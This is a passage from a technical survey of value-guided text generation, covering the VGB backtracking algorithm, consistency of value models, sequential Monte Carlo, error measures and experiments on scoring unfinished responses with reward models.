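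Such delays are plausible in practice. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a finished segment of text is often easier to score than an unfinished one, so a mistake may affect the estimate only once the segment is complete.

Searching for the highest value instead of sampling doesn't always help, since beam search can fail even with exact values. In one example, the base model generates strings of 20 binary digits, all equally likely. A string that starts with 1 has a reward of about 0.002. A string that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. During the first ten digits, the exact value of a prefix, which is the average reward of its completions, is about 0.001 if it starts with 0 and 0.002 if it starts with 1. A beam search that keeps 512 or fewer prefixes therefore discards everything starting with 0 and ends with a reward of 0.002. Sampling strings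 in proportion to their reward would give an average reward of at least 1/3. Beam search does better in other cases, so neither method is always preferable when only the reward matters.

### Consistent value models

Errors stop accumulating if the value model's estimates agree with one another. A value model is consistent if, for every unfinished prefix,

Ŵ(s) = sum over tokens t of p(t | s) · Ŵ(s + t).

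The right-hand side is N(s), so every factor Ŵ(s)/N(s) equals 1, and guidance samples from the distribution proportional to p(y) · Ŵ(y). A consistent model is the exact value function for some other final weight, and its only error is the difference between that weight and the intended one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is then at most √(2 log κ). For κ = 1.1, the bound is 0.44 for text of any length.

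The value model in the three-letter example is inconsistent. Its estimate for a prefix ending in a is 4.8% higher than the total implied by the prefix's extensions, and its estimate for a prefix ending in b is 4.8% lower. A consistent model can have errors just as large and cause far less harm. One example is the exact value function for a final weight that is 0 for strings containing c and otherwise 1.1 for strings ending in a and 1 for strings ending in b. Its estimates are all within a factor of 1.1 of the right ones, but guidance with it changes only the odds of the last letter, so the distance from the target is 0.024 whether the string has 100 letters or 10,000.

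Developers can guarantee consistency by building the value model from a second language model. If that model gives the next token probability p̃(t | s), they define

Ŵ(s + t) = Ŵ(s) · p̃(t | s) / p(t | s).

The estimates are consistent because the probabilities p̃ sum to one, and guiding the base model with them amounts to sampling from the second model. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding that value functions defined this way guide single tokens better than separately trained ones. They add that such functions may be harder to learn. Most value models in use are fitted by regression, which does not ensure consistency. Even consistent estimates can imply the wrong final weight.

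### VGB: guidance that can delete tokens

For value models that are not consistent, Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm called VGB, which sometimes removes the last token instead of adding another. It works as follows, with H the full length of a response:

1. Start from the empty prefix.
2. At the current prefix s, give each possible next token t the weight p(t | s) · Ŵ(s + t), as in ordinary guidance. Give the weight Ŵ(s) to the option of deleting the last token.
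3. With probability 1/2, do nothing. Otherwise pick one of the options with probability proportional to its weight. An empty prefix offers no deletion, and a complete response offers nothing else.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps T. Return the current text if it is complete, and start again if it is not.

The pause in step 3 is a technical device that ensures the process settles into a stable long-run distribution.

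In the three-letter example, an overrated letter is more likely to be added but also more likely to be removed. When the program moves, it deletes the last letter 51.2% of the time if that letter is a and 48.8% if it is b. In the delay example, the information arrives late but still in time to be useful. After a 1, the next move keeps the token and extends the text with probability 0.59, compared with 0.35 after a 0.

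The long-run distribution explains why these corrections are exactly the right size. The prefixes form a tree in which each prefix s is connected to the prefix one token shorter by a link with weight p(s) · Ŵ(s). VGB is a random walk on this tree that chooses among the links at its current position in proportion to their weights. Over a long run, it spends time at each position in proportion to the total weight of the links there. A complete response y has only one link, with weight p(y) · Ŵ(y). If the program uses the exact final weight τ(y) for complete responses, the walk visits them in exactly the target proportions, however wrong the estimates are on unfinished text.

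Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced a walk of this type in 1989 to turn approximate counts of a problem's solutions into nearly uniform random samples of them. VGB extends it to non-uniform base models and to final weights other than 0 and 1. *Approximating #BIS in exp(Õ(n^(1/3))) Time* (2026) uses the original walk for a counting problem and also relies on the fact that, when the weights on complete solutions are exact, errors elsewhere affect only how quickly the walk settles and how much time it spends on complete solutions. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts VGB to models that can fill in a text's positions in any order, and *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a broader family of random processes that can rewind to earlier states.

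### Guarantees and cost

Assume that every estimate on unfinished text is within a factor κ of the exact value, and that the program has the exact final weights. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithms of H and κ,

T of order H² · κ⁴ · log(1/δ)

steps are enough to bring the distribution of complete outputs within a total variation distance δ of the target. The value model's errors affect the running time but not the accuracy that the algorithm can reach. Errors of up to a factor of 2 multiply the bound on the number of steps by 16.

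The number of steps grows with the square of the length because of the backtracking. With exact values, deletion and extension have equal total weight at every unfinished prefix, so the draft's length moves up and down at random, and it takes about H² moves to cover a distance of H. A 1,000-token response therefore takes about a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary guidance, and each step may require a value estimate for every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary is large, the program can instead choose its moves by rejection sampling. The work this takes depends on how much the target raises the probability of any single token.

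A run may also stop on an unfinished text. The proof guarantees a complete response with probability at least 1/(8κH), so repeated runs bring the total computation to the order of H³. Making the walk pause longer at complete responses reduces this to the order of H², which Rohatgi and colleagues suspect may be the best possible for algorithms of this kind. In their trials, they stopped each run at the first complete response, which saves time but can bias the output.

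The number of steps VGB takes looks more reasonable when compared with methods that use no value model. In the three-letter example with strings of length 100, only about 1 base-model string in 4 × 10¹⁷ avoids c, so sampling complete strings until one passes is impractical. Ordinary guidance takes 100 steps but returns a skewed distribution. VGB avoids the skew, and its number of steps grows with the square of the length.

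An error limit that holds for every prefix is a demanding assumption for a learned model. The second theorem replaces it with a limit on averages. For prefixes of each length, drawn from the target distribution, the averages of both Ŵ/W and W/Ŵ must be at most κ. Under this assumption, some branches of the tree may have wildly wrong estimates, and the walk can get stuck in them for a long time. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. With T of order H⁵ · κ⁶ / δ⁴, and with the output taken from a randomly chosen step, all but a fraction δ of the target's probability lies on responses that VGB returns with at least

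δ / (48 · H · κ²)

times their target probability. For H = 100, κ = 1.1 and δ = 0.1, this fraction is about 1 in 58,000. That is a low floor, but it shrinks only in proportion to the length, whereas ordinary guidance can underrepresent half of the target by a factor that grows exponentially. Best-of-N applied to enough VGB outputs can then come close to the target's average reward, if the true reward is available for choosing among them. The fifth power of the length makes the theorem impractical as a recipe (it is ten billion for 100 tokens), though Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to optimise it.

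### What remains without the exact final reward

For some tasks, a program can compute the exact final weight, for example by checking whether a text avoids a banned letter. For human preferences, it usually has only a reward model's estimate. VGB then converges to the distribution proportional to p(y) · Ŵ(y), where Ŵ(y) is the estimated final weight. If those estimates are within a factor κ_end of the true weights, every response has a probability within a factor κ_end² of its target probability. For κ_end = 1.1, that factor is 1.21, regardless of the response's length.

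No algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the true target in this case, because the necessary information is missing. Backtracking prevents errors on unfinished text from accumulating, but it cannot correct a reward model that scores a type of complete response too highly. The coverage problems of best-of-N and soft best-of-N therefore reappear in the distribution that VGB samples from.

### Parallel drafts as an alternative

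VGB has to make its moves one after another. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses sequential Monte Carlo, which works on many drafts at once. The method extends each of N drafts by one token from the base model and weights each draft by the ratio of its new estimated value to its old one. It then draws the next N drafts from the current ones in proportion to these weights, so promising drafts tend to be copied and poor ones dropped.

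With exact final weights, they prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most

H · √(A · (D + 1) / N).

Here A is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of a single token, and D measures the average error of the value model. Under the average-error assumption of VGB's second theorem, D + 1 is at most κ². The result is stronger than that theorem because it limits the distance itself. The computation takes only H rounds if the drafts run in parallel, but it can need many drafts. For 100 tokens with A = 1.5 and κ = 1.1, the formula requires about 1.8 million to guarantee a distance of 0.1.

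Golowich and colleagues prove that if the estimates are wrong by even a constant factor, any method that selects its drafts without looking at later estimates needs a number of drafts that grows with the length H at least in proportion to log H / log log H. Plain sequential Monte Carlo needs on the order of √H drafts even with exact values, although ordinary token-by-token guidance would then be exact with a single draft. Golowich and colleagues remove this particular weakness by accepting or rejecting each extension separately.

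### Error measures that guarantee nothing useful

The condition in VGB's second theorem concerns ratios of values, averaged over text from the target. Developers normally measure something else, such as the average error on text from the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues construct problems in which three natural measures of error are tiny but guidance still fails.

A value model can have a very small average ratio error on base-model text and still fail to guide generation to the target. In one example, the base model writes 40 random binary digits. Only strings that begin with 20 zeros have any final weight, and one of these, with a secret ending, carries about half of the total. The value model is exact for the first 20 digits but contains no information about the secret ending after that. Because the base model writes 20 zeros only about once in a million attempts, the average ratio between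 exact and estimated values on its text is about 1.000001. The target returns the string with the secret ending about half the time, but an algorithm that relies on this value model has to guess the last 20 digits and has about a one in a million chance of getting them right.

**Additive error.** When success is rare, a tiny absolute error can be as large as the value itself. Suppose that exactly one string of 40 binary digits is acceptable, and that the value model returns 0 for the first 20 digits and exact values from then on. The largest error on any prefix is about 0.000001, which is the chance that the correct first half leads to the acceptable string. But an algorithm gets only zeros from the model until it happens to guess the first half correctly, which takes on the order of a million attempts. With 200 digits, and zeros for the first 100, it would take about 10³⁰ attempts.

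A developer can partly remedy this second failure if the additive error is at most a fraction ε of the base model's average final weight on the prompt. The developer adds that maximum error to every estimate, and the adjusted model then satisfies the average-error condition with κ = 1 + 2ε. This requires knowing roughly how often the base model succeeds on the prompt.

**Mean squared error of the log-scale value.** Exponential reweighting uses β · log W, but a small mean squared error on that scale does not ensure accurate sampling. In the third construction, the base model almost always starts with a 1, while the target starts with a 0 half the time and then nearly always follows a secret string. The value model is exact after a 1. After a 0, it gives every continuation the value that belongs to the secret string, so it cannot guide the algorithm to that string. The error is still small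 on base-model text, which rarely starts with a 0, and on target text, which rarely departs from the secret string after a 0. With 100 tokens, at least a quarter of the target's probability lies on responses that the algorithm returns less than 1/2⁹⁷ as often as it should. Averaging higher powers of the error instead of its square does not help.

This last result differs from the one for choosing among complete responses, where a small mean squared error on base-model text is enough for a useful guarantee when coverage is good. In the construction, the target never raises a single token's probability by an exponentially large factor, but the increases multiply over the response, so coverage of the whole response is extremely poor. The proof covers algorithms without access to the true final reward. Rohatgi and colleagues expect algorithms with access to need an impractical number of attempts,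 but they have not proved it.

### Why a low validation loss is not a certificate

The usual regression loss for value models is a squared additive error on text from the base model, so it shares the weaknesses of the first two measures. If the base model succeeds on a prompt once in 1,000 attempts, a value model that returned 0.001 for every prefix would have a mean squared error of about 0.001 against the 0-or-1 marks, but guidance with it would have no effect. On a prompt with a 50% success rate, a much more useful model could easily have a loss a hundred times higher.

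A more relevant test would compare ratios of values on text from the target. This is sometimes feasible for yes-or-no properties, because the base model's successful responses are samples from the target. A developer could cut these responses at various points, estimate the exact value of each prefix by sampling many completions, and compare the results with the value model's estimates. The test takes little compute only when the base model succeeds fairly often, which is when guidance is least needed.

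The constructions are worst cases that place secret strings exactly where the value model has no information. A real value model with a low loss may guide text well, and one that violates every condition in the theorems may still be useful. In experiments by Golowich and colleagues, the error measure in their bound was far larger than the number of drafts, so the bound guaranteed nothing, but the value model still improved the drafts.

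Golowich and colleagues also tested whether that measure predicts success on ten problems from MATH-500, using a 7-billion-parameter process reward model and varying how sharply its scores separated good prefixes from bad ones. Sharper scores often increased both the measured error and the share of correct answers. They suspect that sharp scores eliminate more of the wrong partial solutions but also lose some valid ways of reaching the answer. That loss is a problem for a method that must reproduce the whole target distribution, but it matters little when any correct solution will do.

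## Experiments where the correct values are known

An experiment can measure the effect of a trained value model's errors if a program can check the finished text or compute the exact value of a prefix. The experimenter keeps the base model and the task fixed, changes only the value model or how the method uses it, and can attribute any difference in the output to that change. If the experimenter can also vary the size of the error, the results show how the damage grows with it. No program can check text against human preferences in this way, so these experiments use tasks such as balanced brackets and one-line test cases, and most of the responses are 50 tokens or shorter. The results therefore give little indication of how large a preference-trained scorer's errors are.

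### Small networks trained from samples

Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with ordinary token-by-token guidance, using the same base model and value model for both. The value model was usually a small neural network fitted to the outcomes of base-model samples.

In the three-letter task, valid strings contain no c, and the exact values are easy to learn. Networks were trained on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 samples, for strings of 5 to 10 letters, and about ten outputs were drawn for every valid string. Both methods checked the last letter exactly, so every output was valid and only the distribution of outputs could be wrong. Over ten repetitions, VGB had a lower Kullback-Leibler divergence from the target than the other method, and its advantage grew with string length. So an ordinary trained network's errors also build up along a response, even when the exact values are easy to learn. The number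 of steps VGB took grew roughly with the square of the length when the network had plenty of training data, and apparently faster when it had little.

The parity task tests what happens when information arrives late. The base model writes binary digits in blocks of four or five. The last digit of each block is a check digit, which is 1 if the rest of the block contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The other digits are random, and a response succeeds if every check digit is 0. The digit just before the check digit therefore determines whether the block passes, but a network can predict the result at that point only by learning to tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which gradient descent does slowly. One position later, the network only has to read the check digit.

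With eight blocks of five digits, the networks learned the check positions much sooner than the positions just before them. With a value model at that stage of training, ordinary guidance has to guess the outcome of each block, so it would get all eight right about once in 256 attempts. VGB can delete a bad check digit and the choice that caused it. After the earliest stages of training, VGB found valid responses in less time and fewer steps, and fewer of its runs hit the one-minute limit. Its advantage increased with the length of the response. The conditions of the theorems about VGB do not strictly hold here, because a prefix that is certain to fail has an exact value of zero, which makes any positive estimate infinitely too large as a ratio.

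### Bracket strings

In a balanced string, each closing bracket matches the most recent unclosed opening bracket, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on balanced strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square. They then gave it an opening of 16 round brackets, which it completed correctly only 2.8% of the time. After training a value model on 10,000 completions of this opening, they drew 3,000 completions with each method. No method had access to a validity check.

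| Method | Valid completions | Distinct valid completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Ordinary guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each token | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |

With the same value model, backtracking recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary guidance lost. The momentum variant, which makes the walk less likely to change direction, did so with a fifth of VGB's steps. Always keeping the highest-valued of eight candidate tokens was slightly more accurate still, but it produced only 18 different valid strings. Raising the number of candidates to 32 lowered the accuracy. This is a small example of overoptimization, on one prefix, where the true reward is known.

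VGB took 23 times as many steps as ordinary guidance. A developer who can check finished strings would do better to rerun ordinary guidance until one passes, which would take about 29 steps on average. VGB's higher accuracy is therefore useful mainly when no final check is available.

Rohatgi and colleagues also examined where ordinary guidance made its first mistake, using a prefix on which it succeeded about half the time. The mistake most often came at token 4, 5, 6 or 8 of 17, and the average estimated value dropped soon afterwards. The estimates therefore contained evidence of the mistake well before the end, but ordinary guidance could not use it because it cannot delete tokens.

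A further test measured the distribution of valid strings on 12 prefixes, this time with an exact check at the last position. VGB matched the true positions of the opening brackets better than ordinary guidance on all 12, with an average error of 0.25 against 0.39. The momentum variant was about as inaccurate as ordinary guidance. Sampling from the base model until a string is valid gives exactly the right distribution, but it took 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB. This exact method is practical for strings this short, so VGB's practical value depends on how it performs on longer text.

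Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, had earlier used bracket strings to study deletion without a learned scorer. Their language model's training data contained mostly round brackets, and they prompted it with mostly square ones. They collected the prefixes after which it had written a wrong token, then had it continue from those prefixes again.

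| Tokens erased before continuing | Correct completions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 8 | 79.0% |

Erasing one token barely helped, which suggests that the mistakes usually began earlier. Botta and colleagues attribute them partly to prefixes unlike the model's training data, and a longer deletion gives the model a chance to write a prefix closer to that data.

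They then replaced the known error positions with a trained verifier, a single linear layer that uses the base model's internal representation of a prefix to predict whether it already contains an error. When the verifier rejected a prefix, the program erased a few tokens, replaced them with the model's most likely tokens, and went back to sampling. With up to four deletions of six tokens each, accuracy reached 92.1%, but the test prefixes came from the same collection of mistakes as the verifier's training data. On 10,000 fresh prompts, with deletions of four tokens, errors fell from 240 to 179.

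Even this smaller gain depended on how the program rewrote the erased text. When it sampled the replacement tokens in the usual way, there were 246 errors, no fewer than without a verifier. Detecting a mistake helps little if the base model is likely to make another one. Botta and colleagues analyzed 225 remaining mistakes and found that the program had used all its allowed deletions in every case, so even a perfect verifier could not have corrected them at that point.

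### Pretrained language models

Rohatgi and colleagues next used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, to write test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. A parser checked whether each test case was valid, and both methods used this check at the last token. They again tested whether the valid outputs had the right distribution, this time by comparing them with valid samples from the base model. The table gives means and standard errors over repeated runs (20 according to the paper's caption, 10 according to its appendix).

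| Measure | VGB | Ordinary guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the distribution of list lengths | 69.8 ± 8.0 | 92.2 ± 6.6 |
| Error in the share of object types | 0.017 ± 0.002 | about 0.015 ± 0.003 |
| Share of distinct test cases | 0.374 ± 0.003 | 0.370 ± 0.004 |

The gap in list lengths is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real but not precisely measured. Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that some lengths are harder to generate correctly than others, which biases ordinary guidance. On object types, ordinary guidance had a slightly lower error than VGB, though the difference is within the noise. The two methods were about equally diverse and less diverse than the target.

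The benefit of backtracking also depended on the value model's input. In the main experiment, the input was the average of the base model's internal representations over all the tokens written so far, and VGB was more accurate than ordinary guidance. When the input was the last token's representation alone, the advantage disappeared. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this representation mostly reflects recent tokens. If so, the value of a longer prefix would contain little evidence of an earlier mistake, and so would give VGB little basis for backtracking.

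Botta and colleagues gave CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for writing code, a similar task and varied the verifier's quality from random to perfect. They requested 800 test cases in each run and counted the distinct correct ones.

| Verifier | Distinct correct test cases |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0% ± 4.2 |
| Random scores | 66.3% ± 2.7 |
| Trained | 71.4% ± 1.1 |
| Exact, rule-based | 71.9% ± 2.2 |

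Random scores did no measurable harm, probably because the program could delete at most four tokens on at most four occasions in a response of up to 384 tokens. Replacing the trained verifier with an exact one added only half a percentage point, and allowing ten deletions helped neither verifier. Botta and colleagues conclude that CodeLlama had become the limiting factor, so further work on the verifier would have little effect on this task.

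A value model can also be badly wrong without any training. Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", which it managed in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. Their value model returned 0 for any prefix containing an "e" and otherwise a number that depended only on the prefix's length. Ordinary guidance with these values is equivalent to a standard method of constrained generation, which bans each forbidden token as it comes up without considering how the ban will affect the rest of the sentence. It produced, for example, a story about buying "hamburgars". VGB's sentences were more probable under a larger language model, and this advantage grew as the sentences lengthened from 8 to 32 tokens. GPT-4o-mini also judged VGB's sentence the more coherent of a pair more often, though this is a model's judgment rather than an exact check like the one for the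 letter "e".

### Value models degraded on purpose

*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) varied only the verifier's error, and did so directly rather than through the amount of training data. It used a version of VGB for continuous data that repeatedly adds noise to a sample and removes it again. The target was a known mixture of bell-shaped clusters in two dimensions. Accuracy was measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far points would have to move to turn the sampled distribution into the target. With the error parameter set to 20, this distance was 2.78 after each chain had returned to a finished sample 512 times. After 32,768 returns it was 1.07, close to the 1.00 reached with an exact verifier. Larger errors required more returns but led to similar accuracy, as the theory of VGB predicts when the final reward is exact. Sequential Monte Carlo with a finite number of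 samples still produced clusters in the wrong proportions when the error was large.

Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) had earlier degraded a value model step by step in *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment*. Their first task was translation from English to French, with quality measured by BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. The value model returned a weighted mix of two BLEU scores, one against the correct reference and one against the reference for a randomly chosen other sentence. Shifting the weight towards the wrong reference turned a perfect value model into a useless one. For the second task, avoiding toxic text, they used versions of a toxicity classifier saved at successive stages of its training.

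They compared ordinary beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs, with tree search and with a value-guided beam search that ranks each extended prefix by

α · (log-probability of the prefix) / (its length) + (1 − α) · (its estimated value).

Both value-guided methods outperformed ordinary beam search once the values contained some signal. With accurate values, guided beam search produced almost perfect outputs, while tree search levelled off at a lower quality despite using about ten times the computing time on translation. With random values, neither method did worse than ordinary beam search.

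That last result came from tuning α. For each noise level, Josifoski and colleagues tried five settings on 80 examples and used the best one in the test. When the values were almost perfect, the best α was 0.01, which puts nearly all the weight on the value model. When the values came almost entirely from the wrong reference, it was 0.75. They explain that tuning selected settings that ignored useless values. The remaining weight of 0.25 on the values probably made little difference, since a random sentence shares few phrases with any plausible translation and would give nearly every candidate a score close to zero.

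The experiment therefore does not measure how a bad value model affects the text at a fixed guidance strength. The tuning also required the true quality measure for its 80 examples. A developer who judged the outputs with the faulty value model would have had no reason to turn the guidance down.

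## Tests of preference-trained scorers on unfinished text

Researchers test preference-trained scorers against human labels, other models or sampled endings. Testing a scorer on prefixes is harder than on complete responses, because preference datasets rarely include judgements of unfinished text.

### What a score means before the response ends

A reward model can score any text, including half a sentence. But the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the scores of complete responses, so training does not directly constrain the scores of unfinished ones. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can minimise this loss and still give prefixes arbitrary scores. In the paper's example, a model returns 0 for every unfinished response and a proper score once the response is complete. This model could rank complete responses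 with excellent accuracy, but using it for guidance would have no effect until the last token.

That proof concerns what training allows, but a real network uses the same weights for finished and unfinished text, so its prefix scores might still be informative. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven reward models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters in the standard way. On held-out pairs, they ranked 84% to 94% of complete responses correctly, but only 48% to 60% when given only the first half of each response. The scores were also erratic. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score typically changed by about 3 points from one token to the next, enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to 95% under the Bradley-Terry formula. The quality of a response can't plausibly change that much at every token.

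*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports more favourable results. Across 50 prompts, a reward model's scores after the first block of tokens had a correlation of 0.51 with its scores for the finished responses, and its scores after the third block had a correlation of 0.97. These results are compatible with Nikulkov's, because if some prompts get higher scores than others at every length, the correlation across prompts can be high even when the model can't rank two openings for the same prompt. The correlation can also rise with each block because the partial response contains more of the finished one.

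Rashid's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (2026), compared a reward model's choices with those of two people on 40 pairs of summaries. Rashid cut ten pairs at each of 25%, 50% and 75% of their length and left ten complete. The two people chose the summary in each pair that looked more likely to lead to a good completion. Excluding ties, the reward model agreed with them on 50%, 43% and 50% of the partial pairs, respectively, and on 80% of the complete ones. With so few pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the model's scores for partial summaries may have contained some information that the test missed.

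### Training on cut-off pairs

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues proposed in 2024 is PARGS, the variant of ARGS that Chittepu and colleagues later used as a baseline. It cuts both responses in a preference pair after the same number of tokens, keeps the original label, and trains on the openings with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, for many different lengths. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, they prove, the scores of two prefixes s and s′ satisfy

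σ(r(s) − r(s′)) = P(judges prefer the response that begins with s to the one that begins with s′).

This gives a prefix score a definite meaning, but the probability refers to the responses in the preference dataset. The base model may continue the same prefix quite differently.

A single score per prefix also can't always match all these probabilities. Suppose responses beginning with A always have a reward of 0, those beginning with C always have 10, and those beginning with B have 10 or −10 with equal chance. B beats A half the time, so A and B need equal scores. But C almost always beats A and beats B only 75% of the time, so A and B also need different scores.

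PARGS also has a problem with the distribution it samples from. Rashid and colleagues show that prefix scores define a separate target distribution for each length, and that the probability of the next token is proportional to a ratio of two of these targets. The targets for different lengths are generally inconsistent with one another, so PARGS does not sample from the one distribution that best balances reward against divergence from the base model. They accept this to keep the method fast.

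Keeping the original label when a response is cut short assumes that the rejected response was already worse at that point. Rashid tested this by cutting rejected summaries at 25% or 50% of their length and having the base model write three completions of each. The reward model scored the preferred summary above all three completions 62% of the time for the shorter openings and 60% for the longer ones. Rashid considers the assumption reasonable on average, but in the other cases, about 40%, at least one completion of the rejected opening scored as high as the preferred summary or higher.

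PARGS scored higher than ARGS on summaries but not clearly higher on dialogue. When both methods always picked the token with the highest total score, PARGS summaries earned an average reward of 2.06 and ARGS summaries 1.57, as measured by a separate reward model trained on complete responses. On dialogue, both averaged −0.97. Sampling tokens instead raised PARGS to −0.88, but this was not a clear improvement over ARGS in Rashid's significance test (p = 0.46). Best-of-10 reached 0.17 on the same dialogue prompts.

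### Low scores for the best opening

A year later, the same group reported a different fault in its own method. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove that training on cut-off pairs can give the opening of the best response a lower score than another opening. In their example, the best response and two poor ones share an opening s, while a mediocre response begins with s′. In the dataset's three comparisons, the best response beats the mediocre one, which beats each of the poor ones. Responses that begin with s win only one comparison in three, so training makes σ(r(s) − r(s′)) equal to 1/3 and scores s 0.69 points lower than s′.

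Rashid and colleagues raise the same objection to value models that predict the average reward, as in controlled decoding. Suppose the base model's completions of prefix s earn a reward of 6 or −6 with equal chance, while its completions of prefix s′ always earn 4. The average is 0 for s and 4 for s′, although only s can lead to the best response. They argue that a prefix should instead get the score of its best possible completion. Training for their scorer, FaRMA, alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and a second loss that pushes V(s) towards the largest V(s + t) over all next tokens t.

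Whether the average is wrong here depends on how the rest of the text is generated. s′ is the better choice if the base model finishes the text without guidance, but s is better if later guidance can reliably avoid the bad ending. The quantity β · log W, which Zhou and colleagues prove is right for exponential reweighting, accounts for this difference. At β = 1 it is higher for s (5.3, compared with 4 for s′), and at β = 10 it is higher for s′ (4, compared with 1.7 for s).

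Aiming at the best completion is risky because a maximum over the whole vocabulary tends to pick tokens whose scores are too high, including tokens that the base model would almost never generate.

FaRMA averaged a reward of 2.05 on summaries, compared with 1.56 for PARGS and 1.15 for controlled decoding. On dialogue, FaRMA averaged 1.80 and PARGS 1.63, a difference of about one standard error. FaRMA scores every possible next token in one pass, which cut the time for 100 summaries from 31 minutes to 5. The network design and the training target both changed, so the results don't show how much the target contributed.

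### Agreement between openings and complete responses

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed a requirement they call score consistency. If one complete response scores at least as high as another, each of its openings must score at least as high as the other's opening of the same length. They argue that a scorer with this property will guide a model to the highest-scoring response, whether the method chooses text one token, block or sentence at a time.

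To see how far existing reward models are from this, they used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies, and measured

agreement at length t = share of pairs in which r(opening of the preferred reply) > r(opening of the rejected reply).

Agreement was 57% for openings of 5 tokens and 60% for openings of 50. The ideal given for comparison is 100%, but reward models do not match all the labels in this dataset even for complete replies. Nikulkov's standard model matched 72.2% of the labels.

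Nikulkov also improved prefix scores by adding two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. One penalizes differences between each prefix score and the final score, and the other penalizes differences between neighbouring prefix scores. On half-length replies from the same dataset, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 66.1%.

| Test | Scorer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, human labels on HH-RLHF | Standard reward model | 57% at 5 tokens, 60% at 50 tokens |
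| Nikulkov, same dataset | Standard reward model | 53.3% at half length, 72.2% when complete |
| Nikulkov, same dataset | Trained at every position | 66.1% at half length, 72.5% when complete |
| Rashid, two people judging summaries | Standard reward model | 43% at half length, 80% when complete |

Xie and colleagues also used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 to estimate which openings people would prefer. Reward models agreed with these AI judges on more than 65% of pairs at every length. But the judges favoured the opening of the preferred reply in fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens, and fewer than 65% at 50. Xie and colleagues conclude that enforcing score consistency could make a scorer worse at assessing meaning. The 5-token figure may be partly due to ties, since the judges could rate two openings as equal and the formula counts a tie as a failure.

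The judges were asked which partial answer was better, but guidance requires predicting which is likely to end well. A reply that begins with a clarifying question may look unhelpful at 5 tokens and still turn out best. Agreement between a reward model and an AI judge could also come from shared biases, and Rashid's small trial with people found no agreement beyond chance on partial summaries.

### SP-PRM

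Xie and colleagues' own method, SP-PRM, turns a reward model into a scorer for prefixes in four steps:

1. Cut each preference pair at random lengths, five on average, and keep the label.
2. Score both openings with a second reward model, and discard the pair if this model disagrees with the label.
3. Give the remaining pairs a weight of 1/H, where H is the entropy (uncertainty) of the second model's predicted preference. The weight is 1.4 when its two scores are nearly equal and 5.2 when they are 3 points apart.
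4. Train on the weighted pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The second model is an ordinary reward model trained on complete responses, so its scores for openings are not guaranteed to be meaningful either. Xie and colleagues rely on its agreement with the AI judges. After training, agreement with the dataset's labels was still only about 65% at 50 tokens.

The next table gives the percentage of dialogue prompts on which GPT-4 rated an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's guided output as better than or equal to its unguided output.

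| Method | Original reward model | Cut-off pairs without steps 2 and 3 | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 52.7 | 47.7 | 55.3 |
| Beam search over tokens | 59.0 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Beam search over 30-token blocks | 66.0 | 62.0 | 70.3 |
| Rejection sampling of segments | 65.7 | 64.3 | 67.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 67.3 | 65.0 | 71.3 |
| Best-of-64 | 70.3 | 66.0 | 75.0 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, which would give each one a standard error of nearly 3 points. Any single difference is therefore uncertain, but the direction is the same in every row. Training on cut-off pairs without the second model, which is close to the PARGS recipe, produced worse text than using the reward model unchanged. Some of these outputs were repetitive and incoherent.

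SP-PRM did not always help. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it lowered the best-of-16 figure from 69.0% to 67.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 1-billion-parameter model solved 54.0% without guidance and 45.5% with token-level guidance from ARGS. Adding SP-PRM to ARGS recovered most of that loss, raising the figure to 52.5%, but the model still did slightly better without guidance.

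### Why 100% agreement is the wrong target

An exact value model would also fall short of full agreement, because a response that starts well can end badly. Suppose the base model turns opening A into a good reply 70% of the time and opening B 40% of the time. If we sample one completion of each, A's is better with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and B's with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In the remaining cases they are equally good, so people have no reason to prefer either. An exact value model always scores A higher, so it agrees with people on 0.42 / 0.54 = 78% of the pairs in which one reply is better.

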